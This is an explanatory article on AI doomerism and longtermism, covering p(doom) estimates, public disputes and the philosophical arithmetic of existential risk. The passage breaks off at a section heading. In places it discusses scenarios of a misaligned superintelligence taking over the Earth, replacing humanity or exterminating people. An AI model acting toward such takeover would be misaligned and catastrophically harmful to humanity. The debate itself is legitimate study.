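# Doomerism and longtermism in the AI risk debate: their claims, their critics and their effect on public opinion

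## What doomers and longtermists believe, and who opposes them

Doomerism is the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people is likely to kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions today.

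Critics often attack doomerism and longtermism as a single creed. Many people do hold both views, and some of those who first developed the case for fearing AI also developed the case for caring about the far future. But doomerism is a forecast of what AI will do, while longtermism is a moral judgment about whose lives count, so either could be true even if the other is false.

### The vocabulary

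An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential for a good future. This includes a future where people survive but have no say over what happens to them. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Doomers predict that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it, and that people will lose any conflict with a misaligned superintelligence.

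A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure can depend heavily on what counts as comparable. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, starts from the point at which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he gives a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war along the way. Taking that 30% as a share of the remaining 80% adds 24 percentage points. Assuming AI gets that far, his p(doom) is therefore 20% if doom means extinction and 44% if it means any existential catastrophe.

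Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, which is more than saving 5,000 for certain.

### Who counts as a doomer

The label covers people who disagree a great deal. At one end, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. At the other end, people put the risk at around 10%. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%.

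Other well-known estimates fall in between, but they are often for different events. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whom Wennerberg also quotes, gave a "maybe 20%" chance of misaligned AI disrupting normal life within a year, counting collateral damage such as a major war as well as death and enslavement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really really badly" while describing himself as "relatively an optimist", according to Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Neither number is a probability of extinction.

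Many people called doomers reject the word. It is often an insult, and it suggests fatalism, whereas most of them are trying to prevent the outcome they fear. Alexander has published an essay explaining why he is less of a doomer than some, and he says he is more hopeful about alignment than is typical of people who think about AI safety. Journalists use the term more neutrally. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely uses it for a small but influential community of researchers and policy experts. His interviewees include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

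### One view without the other

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), Alexander argued that people can warn about existential risk without appealing to longtermism. He said that talking about future generations is an inefficient way to alarm people about something that will also kill them and everyone they know in the short term. Most people who worry about existential risk think the danger falls before 2100, within the lifetimes of many people now living.

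Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco area, warns of a danger to people alive today. It prints posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL", and police have arrested some of its members for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The economist Tyler Cowen cares about the distant future but has argued against the predictions of doom. He thinks faster economic and technological progress is one of the best ways to improve that future. AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, accepted in a 2025 position paper that long-term risks deserve some attention, but found longtermism and the focus on human-level AI too weak a basis for setting its priorities.

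| | Case rests on longtermism | Case does not rest on longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| **Treats AI as a grave threat to humanity's survival** | Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind much of the early work on both ideas | Stop AI, which warns people about their own deaths |
| **Does not** | Tyler Cowen, who wants faster progress for the sake of the long run | AlgorithmWatch, which puts AI's present social and political effects first |

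The table is simplified, but every combination in it has a real example. Bostrom belongs in the top row only in the broad sense of the label, and members of Stop AI may privately hold any view about future generations.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reports that over several years longtermists have shifted somewhat from extinction toward AI risks that humanity would survive. She suggests this is because alignment looks more promising than it did, AI has advanced quickly and the American government has become more worrying. She also thinks the shift may be partly sociological, but is unsure how much weight to give it.

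Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they say drives the pursuit of advanced AI. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, objects that Torres writes as though anyone who believes one of these ideas believes the rest.

### From a mailing-list worry to a public quarrel

Yudkowsky began his career wanting to build human-level AI, then came to think that such a system could be very hard to control. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel remembers him visiting the New York company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AI, or at least to think hard about making it safe. Much of the later argument developed among the rationalists, an online and Bay Area community concerned with clear reasoning. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute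 at Oxford in 2005. Torres tells this part of the history disapprovingly in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*.

The moral view got its name in 2017, when the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill coined "longtermism". The term caught on in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and that funds much work on existential risk. In a 2022 article in The Conversation, the philosopher Katie Steele described how the idea made headlines that year. In August MacAskill published a book on it, endorsed by Elon Musk. In November a company founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent backers, collapsed.

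On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The *Statement* called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. More than 350 people signed at the outset, including Hinton and Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Bill Gates, and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The organisers said in their preamble that they wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them.

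People have read too much into the sentence. It contains no probability, date or policy, and it does not mention future generations. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and cared only about people now alive could honestly have signed it. The signatures therefore show that many leading researchers and executives thought the risk serious enough to work on, but not that they were doomers in the strict sense or longtermists in any sense.

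The argument intensified in the autumn of 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might be gone within five years. Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter instead, and Alexander answered with his own. In November, Pinker published a very long reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which mocked the idea that a superintelligence would first cure most diseases and then exterminate us with biological weapons. That scenario comes from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander had co-written the year before.

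### The opponents, by what they dispute

AI ethicists and their allies dispute the priority given to extinction risk. They are concerned with the harm AI does now. When the 2023 statement came out, Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that critics pointed to algorithms that amplify harm, exploited labour, stolen data, and the energy and materials that AI consumes. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, by a software writer, adds false matches by facial recognition, sexual images made without consent and court filings that cite invented cases. The statement's organisers had not denied these harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks to be tackled alongside extinction. The two sides disagree about whether the public and its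 governments can attend to both.

Some of these critics also question motives. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), contends that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising, since a machine powerful enough to end the world would also be worth a massive share of society's resources. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. The charge is somewhat persuasive against executives who are raising money, but much less so against retired professors or activists who get themselves arrested outside OpenAI, and a self-interested warning can still be true. The left is also divided on the risk. Two days before Seymour's article appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation, another left-wing magazine, to be afraid and called for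 aggressive regulation.

Other opponents dispute the prediction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for the phrase "AI as normal technology", expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while firms, laws and habits adapt. Alexander agrees that diffusion is hard and estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable to commonplace at work, but he thinks AI could improve faster than it spreads. He gives even odds that, after AI becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will take less than ten years to be doing half of them. He also gives even odds that AI will clearly surpass the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of reaching that same point. If he is right, superhuman systems will arrive while offices are still installing ordinary ones, too soon for the slow adaptation that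 Narayanan and Kapoor count on.

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through clever humans up to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the record. In 2023 Pinker was pointing out that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon; by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander clearly has the stronger case on whether AI keeps getting more capable. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because it concerns how quickly a very clever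 system could act on the physical world, and mathematical proofs are little evidence of that.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes both complaints in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that AI carries many real risks but dismisses extinction by 2030, and he thinks that constant talk of it has made matters worse.

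Accelerationists want AI sooner because they fear that illnesses will go uncured and growth will be lost while regulators hesitate. Longtermists argue that even a small cut in existential risk is worth a long wait, because a lost future can't be recovered. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* replies that if AI systems replaced humanity, they would still exist afterwards and the universe would be intact. On this view, the loss of eight billion human lives would be "an absolute disaster", but a short-term one rather than the astronomical loss on which the longtermist argument depends. This reply works only if a future run by AI could have value, which many people would deny.

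Finally, some philosophers reject longtermists' moral arithmetic. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The project would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, the same as a 1% chance of saving a million people today. Some philosophers reply that nobody can know a probability that small, let alone act on it. Others hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed but would not wrong the trillions who were never born.

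## The philosophical case for putting the far future first, and its critics

Longtermists' moral calculations grew out of a 1984 thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with a war that kills everyone. Humanity would probably recover from the first war, though rebuilding would take centuries. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, even though it kills only slightly more people, because it would also prevent every life that might have followed. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) starts from Parfit's comparison and then criticizes the arguments later philosophers built on it.

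### From a thought experiment to a number

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that the region around each star could support ten billion people. The supercluster could then hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would lose about that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If future people could exist as computer simulations, the figure rises to about 10²⁹ a second.

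Although delay causes losses on that scale, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" and worry about speed afterwards. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could realistically bring space settlement forward by years or decades. Over a future of a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of the total, as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never settling space.

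Bostrom's argument doesn't require accepting all of utilitarianism. It assumes that future lives would be worth living, that a person's welfare counts no less because many others are also happy or because that person lives later, and that lives that never come to exist count as a loss. On a person-affecting view they are not a loss, and speed matters much more, an idea he returned to in a 2026 paper.

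In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument could do without the galaxies. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reconstructs the sum. Suppose that one billion people live on Earth at any one time, and that this goes on for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. Its expected value is

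10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

So a cut in risk too small for anyone to notice would be worth a hundred million lives, a hundred times as much as a project certain to save a million people today.

Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb he named maxipok, under which people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Some longtermists now think the rule is too narrow. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions whether someone who accepts strong longtermism should focus on existential risk alone.

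### Greaves and MacAskill's premises

The most careful version of the argument is *The case for strong longtermism*, by the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). It defends a claim about value and a claim about duty. The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future can begin as late as a hundred years from now.

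Greaves and MacAskill start from the number of people to come. *Summary*, Thornley's digest of their paper, gives the calculation. If humanity has even a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion. Any real chance of settling space or creating digital minds makes the number much larger, and Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

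A vast future matters to our choices only if we can change it, and most of what we do today will make no difference in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions persist. Extinction is permanent, and survival tends to continue because people who get through a dangerous century can have descendants. Anything that determines whether humanity survives or goes extinct therefore has lasting effects.

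They then compare the cost of improving the odds with the cost of helping people now, which they take to be $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. The last column below repeats their calculations with the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴ lives.

| Use of the money | Cost | Chance of averting catastrophe | Lives per $100, with 10²⁴ to come | Lives per $100, with 10¹⁴ to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
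| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 0.02 |
| Aligning superintelligence | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Best charities helping people now | – | – | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If 10²⁴ lives are still to come, every longtermist project beats the charities by a huge margin. If the figure is 10¹⁴, asteroid detection falls far behind the charities and pandemic prevention falls slightly behind. The argument for these two projects therefore depends on space settlement or digital minds, and not just on the Earth staying habitable for a long time. (The first asteroid surveys were better value, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate that work in the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents per expected life.) Only the AI project still wins comfortably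 on the Earth-only figure, but its estimate is the least certain in the table. Astronomers can count asteroids and work out how often they hit, whereas the 1 in 100,000 used for AI is a judgment about what a reasonable person might believe.

The claim about duty needs a further premise, because an act can be best without being obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill propose that we ought to choose one of the best options when it does far more good than the rest, requires little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral rule. They think that giving money to prevent pandemics or guide the development of AI meets all these conditions. Critics can reject the premise even if they accept the arithmetic. Some hold that duties to repair past wrongs come first, and some accuse longtermism of neglecting people oppressed by the present order.

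### How AI came to dominate the case

Bostrom's 2003 argument did not depend on which catastrophe threatened humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risks from specific causes. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He estimated the combined risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers at one in ten thousand, the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, and the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten, more than half of the total.

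These are one man's considered judgments, but others who study such risks have given totals at least as high. Participants in a 2008 conference at Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. A longtermist who accepts numbers like these, and thinks money can help reduce the risk from AI, will make AI one of the highest priorities.

Apart from the risk of extinction, AI matters to longtermists because a superintelligence could be powerful enough to fix the values that govern the world for a very long time. Influencing those values now might therefore prevent a future full of miserable lives, and nearly every moral view holds that preventing such a future is important. Greaves and MacAskill use this point to answer people who do not regard extinction as a great loss, or who expect the long-run future to be bad.

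### Why a dangerous world has a small future

Thorstad denies the seemingly obvious claim that the more danger humanity is in, the more important it is to reduce the danger. He does so while accepting the longtermists' premises that expected value is a guide to choice and that extra happy lives make the world better.

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, and suppose that neither ever changes. The chance of getting through this century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century, each multiplied by the chance of surviving it, gives the expected value of the future:

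v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future of humanity is worth only 4v, the value of four centuries, because we probably won't last much longer than that. At 0.1% per century, it is worth 999v.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which counts both this century and the usual future after it. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk r.

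Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, halving it adds ten percentage points to our chance of reaching a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.5v, or half a century's value. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one point, but to the chance of a future worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.5v. Even removing this century's risk entirely would be worth no more than v. If we measure the cut in percentage points instead, pessimism weakens the case, because going from 20% to 19% gains only 0.05v, while going from 2% to 1% gains 0.5v.

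A longtermist will object that later centuries could be much better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of each century grow over time. If growth is linear, the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as the present one, and if it is quadratic, a hundred times. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

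| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Growth in the value of future centuries can make the stakes astronomical, but only for someone who already thinks the world is fairly safe. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century, even with quadratic growth. Cubic growth, which might follow if people spread through space in every direction, raises that to about 60 times. Assuming that our actions also lower the risk in every future century doesn't help much. With a 20% risk and no growth, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of the present century's value, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 times that value.

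The models also show a problem with Bostrom's 2013 calculation, in which he imagined a tiny increase in humanity's chance of lasting a full billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to bring its risk below roughly two in a million per century, about a hundred thousand times lower than the estimates of Ord and others for this century. Even a tiny chance would therefore require transforming the world, mostly in centuries that we can't influence.

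Other dangers also reduce the benefit. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving life-years by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models gave $18 to $50 per life-year, which would be better value than almost anything else. Thorstad reworked that model with a 20% total risk per century, so that people saved from a plague might still die in some other catastrophe, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost was $35,000 to $100,000. He puts the best global health charities at about $100 per life-year. A model with far more frequent biological catastrophes gave a lower cost, $250 to $1,000, so the result depends a good deal on how common one thinks they are.

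Thorstad's assumptions weaken the case for spending on AI risk less than the case for spending on pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill guess that a billion dollars buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. In Thorstad's simplest model, with a 20% risk and ten billion lives per century, the future that the money might save is worth five centuries, or fifty billion lives. The expected gain is therefore 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, compared with $4,000 for the charities. If the guess is right, spending on AI is still the better buy, but it is about twice as good instead of forty trillion times. Thorstad likewise concludes that work on existential risk may be one good cause among several, not that it is worthless.

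If Thorstad's models are right, he writes in *Guest Post*, many people in this debate "may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents". Longtermists who call the situation desperate weaken the case for astronomical stakes, and critics who call the danger exaggerated strengthen it.

### The time of perils

Thorstad's models assume that existential risk stays constant forever, but many longtermists think it won't. According to the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now because we have acquired powerful technology before learning to control it, but it will fall to a very low level if we survive. The astronomer Carl Sagan described other civilisations that might have passed through such a period or failed to.

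If the hypothesis is true, the case for astronomical stakes returns. Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, and write S for the value of the long, safe future that follows it. Nearly all the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then comes from

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

That is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, times the prize, S. If the danger lasts only for this century, N is 1 and the value is f × r × S. In that case, pessimism strengthens the longtermist's argument, because a higher risk, r, makes the same fractional cut more valuable.

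The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the world becomes afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, each century has the same value v, and this century's risk is cut by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 16v if the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, and 160v if it falls to 0.01%. If the risk takes twenty centuries to fall to 0.01%, the cut is worth only 3v, and if it takes fifty, 0.1v. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. That person should put great effort into surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year is almost certain to die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

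Thorstad examines three reasons for thinking that the danger will pass, and finds each too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser, as Ord hopes, by developing civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting all nations would multiply the number of people a government cares about by at most twenty, while the argument works only if risk falls by a factor of thousands.

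The second reason is an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad regards this as one of the best arguments available. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can itself produce dangerous technology. The model also assumes that a society allocates its resources optimally, and real societies tend to neglect threats they share with others.

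The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from an asteroid, but natural dangers are a very small part of the total risk Ord estimates. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would find itself "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

### How likely is lasting safety?

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell thinks Thorstad has set himself too easy a task, because longtermists needn't show that the time of perils is real, or even probable. He argues that "even just a 1% chance" of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous (quoted in Thorstad 2025, *Epistemics (Part 10)*).

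The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to one in ten million per century, so that humanity can expect to last about a billion years more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160,000 centuries. Someone who gives that scenario only a 1% chance, and thinks the cut worthless otherwise, should still value it at 1,600 centuries. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes the same reply with other numbers. He supposes a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Together these divide the value of the future by a hundred, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² lives.

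Thorstad responds that 1% is a high probability for such a specific scenario. It requires risk to be startlingly high today, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and stay that low for perhaps a billion years without exception. If risk returned to 20% in just one century out of every hundred, humanity could expect to last only a few hundred more centuries, however safe the other ninety-nine were. He adds that anyone can invent scenarios with huge stakes, and gives the example of a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he assigns a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yetter-Chappell replies in the comments that no such fantasy is remotely as credible as a time of perils, and that Thorstad's original paper called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive but did not show it to be nearly impossible.

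Yetter-Chappell is right that weak arguments for a hypothesis don't justify ignoring it when so much depends on it. But his reply needs a reason to put the probability at 1% rather than one in a billion, and the best candidate is the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, on the ground that the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper.

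EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists seven reasons the researcher Carl Shulman gave in 2022 for expecting risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Some involve ordinary technology, such as cheap detection of germs and supply chains short enough to rebuild after a disaster. Others depend on AI. Aligned systems could block misaligned ones, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. These reasons differ from an appeal to growing wisdom because people forget and governments fall, while a system that copies its goals without error and controls every rival might keep risk down indefinitely.

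Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds that a constant rate is the wrong way to model the risk from AI. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist, so the risk builds up year after year. The arrival of superintelligence may be a one-time risk. Treating every danger as permanent gives results that are hard to believe. At the 0.1% annual risk used in the British government's Stern Review of climate economics, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Rendall puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that the estimate was his subjective judgment and that 0.5% felt too low.

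The dispute about astronomical stakes depends on the probability that risk will soon fall close to zero and stay there. Thorstad's models barely weaken the longtermist case if that probability is around 5%, but they mostly succeed if it is one in a trillion. Nobody has a method for measuring it. A figure as low as one in a trillion seems overconfident, given how little anyone knows about what superintelligence could do, but Rendall's figure is little more than a hunch.

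The answer also changes what people must believe to accept longtermism. One commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post observed that the original argument needed only a dangerous technology and a large future, while the repaired one also needs a technology that can remove every other danger. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has much less reason to accept the repaired argument. Its hoped-for future also includes a power that nobody could ever overthrow, which some people would consider a catastrophe in itself.

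Thorstad also questions how large the future population will be. Longtermists often assume that people will fill whatever space they have, but birth rates fall as countries grow richer, and standard projections allow for a world population well below one billion. Bentham's Bulldog replies that giving only a 1% chance to a civilisation that tries to create as many happy lives as possible reduces the expected number of future lives only by a factor of 100. Thorstad accepts that the longtermist argument still works after some reductions of this size, but doubts that it would after one for every objection. He would like longtermists to argue for their probabilities directly.

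### Cluelessness

Even if the future is vast, we may not know which of our actions would improve it. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road delays the cars behind by a few seconds. That changes when people get home, and eventually which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants might start a terrible war, which the driver can't take into account when deciding whether to stop.

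Greaves and MacAskill call this simple cluelessness, and it isn't a serious problem for them. The driver has no reason to think stopping is more likely than driving on to produce a tyrant, or less likely to produce a great doctor. The unknown effects cancel in expectation, so the driver can decide based on the known ones.

The objection has more force when we have particular reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no idea how to weigh them. Fully protecting the Earth from asteroids, for example, would require a way to deflect large ones, but the same technology could steer an asteroid towards us. Even Ord, who is deeply worried about extinction, thinks research into deflection would be a bad idea. Research on AI alignment may have the same problem, if it makes AI systems more useful and so encourages companies to build stronger ones sooner. The good and bad effects don't neatly cancel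 in these cases. Any exact probability would be arbitrary, and two sensible people could choose figures that support opposite conclusions.

Greaves and MacAskill examine several versions of this worry, including the view that a rational person should sometimes use a range of probabilities instead of one. They conclude that none defeats their argument. Their best reply is that a longtermist who doesn't know which project to support can pay for research into the question, or invest the money until someone knows more. This helps only if research can make such questions clearer and there is time to wait. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may not have that time.

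Cluelessness is also a problem for people who would rather help the poor today. A charity that saves a child from malaria with a bed net also affects the size of later populations, the growth of economies and the politics of future countries. If unforeseeable effects make it impossible to judge work on AI, they also make it impossible to judge bed nets, unless one decides that only the near future counts. The charity does have an advantage, since nobody doubts that its immediate effect is good.

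The objection weakens the claim that longtermism applies to many decisions more than it weakens the core view. Looking for large asteroids is almost certainly not harmful, and its benefits would last. For most decisions, nobody can identify an option with such clear long-run benefits, and Thorstad argues in a separate paper, "The scope of longtermism", that far-future effects therefore don't settle them. Some longtermists have moved towards a similar view. In "Minimal and Expansive Longtermism", Greaves and Tarsney accept that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is true.

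### Fanaticism

Maximizing expected value can require strange gambles. Suppose the choice is between saving a billion people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁴. The gamble saves a trillion lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain rescue, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a good outcome can always beat a certain benefit if the outcome is good enough.

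Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism. Their first reply is that rejecting fanaticism creates its own problems. Suppose you are certain to save a million people, and someone offers to multiply that number by ten in return for cutting your chance of success by a thousandth of its current value. The trade looks excellent, and so does each repeat of it. After 20,000 such trades, your chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to either refuse a trade that looks as good as the one before or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

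They also reply that the relevant probabilities aren't so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. They estimate that spending a billion dollars would have at least ten times that chance of averting an AI catastrophe.

Whether this reply works depends on how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. In the eighteenth century the Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of around 10⁻⁵. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has proposed 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is right at Condorcet's threshold and above the other two. Their figure for the asteroid project, one in 300 billion, is above only Monton's.

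But these figures are only the chances of averting a catastrophe. A vast future also requires the world to become permanently safe. If the chance of lasting safety is 1%, the AI figure falls to one in ten million, which is also below Borel's line. Thorstad's complaint about giving up zeroes applies even more strongly here. Each time a longtermist answers an objection by saying that a small chance is enough, the combined probability falls, and the argument depends more on fanaticism.

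Bentham's Bulldog, a longtermist, thinks the future's expected value is infinite because there is some chance that people will discover how to create infinitely many happy minds. A commenter pointed out that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely valuable, then every action is infinitely valuable, since some chance remains whatever we do. The calculation would then give us no reason to prefer preventing extinction to doing nothing.

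A longtermist who shares Rendall's view of lasting safety doesn't need to go that far. If the risk from AI is 5% or 10%, a government that could noticeably lower it would be making an ordinary bet with a very large prize. An individual donor faces much longer odds. If a billion dollars buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, a $100 gift buys a chance of about one in a trillion. Those odds look reasonable only if we judge the donations together, as we do with votes in an election.

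## Judging AI risk by the interests of people alive today

A high p(doom) can alarm even people who don't care about distant generations. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance that AI kills all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance amounts to 800 million. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so a 10% risk is as bad in expectation as about thirteen extra years of ordinary deaths.

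These calculations assume that the catastrophe would come within the lifetimes of people alive today, which most doomers expect. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, write in *The Problem* (2024) that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

Safety work looks less cost-effective when future generations are left out. If a billion dollars buys a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, as Greaves and MacAskill guessed, it saves 80,000 of the people now alive in expectation, at $12,500 each. The best charities can save a life for about a third of that, so a donor who wants to save as many people as possible today should prefer them. But $12,500 is far less than the millions of dollars per life that governments often spend on safety rules.

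### A threshold of 97%

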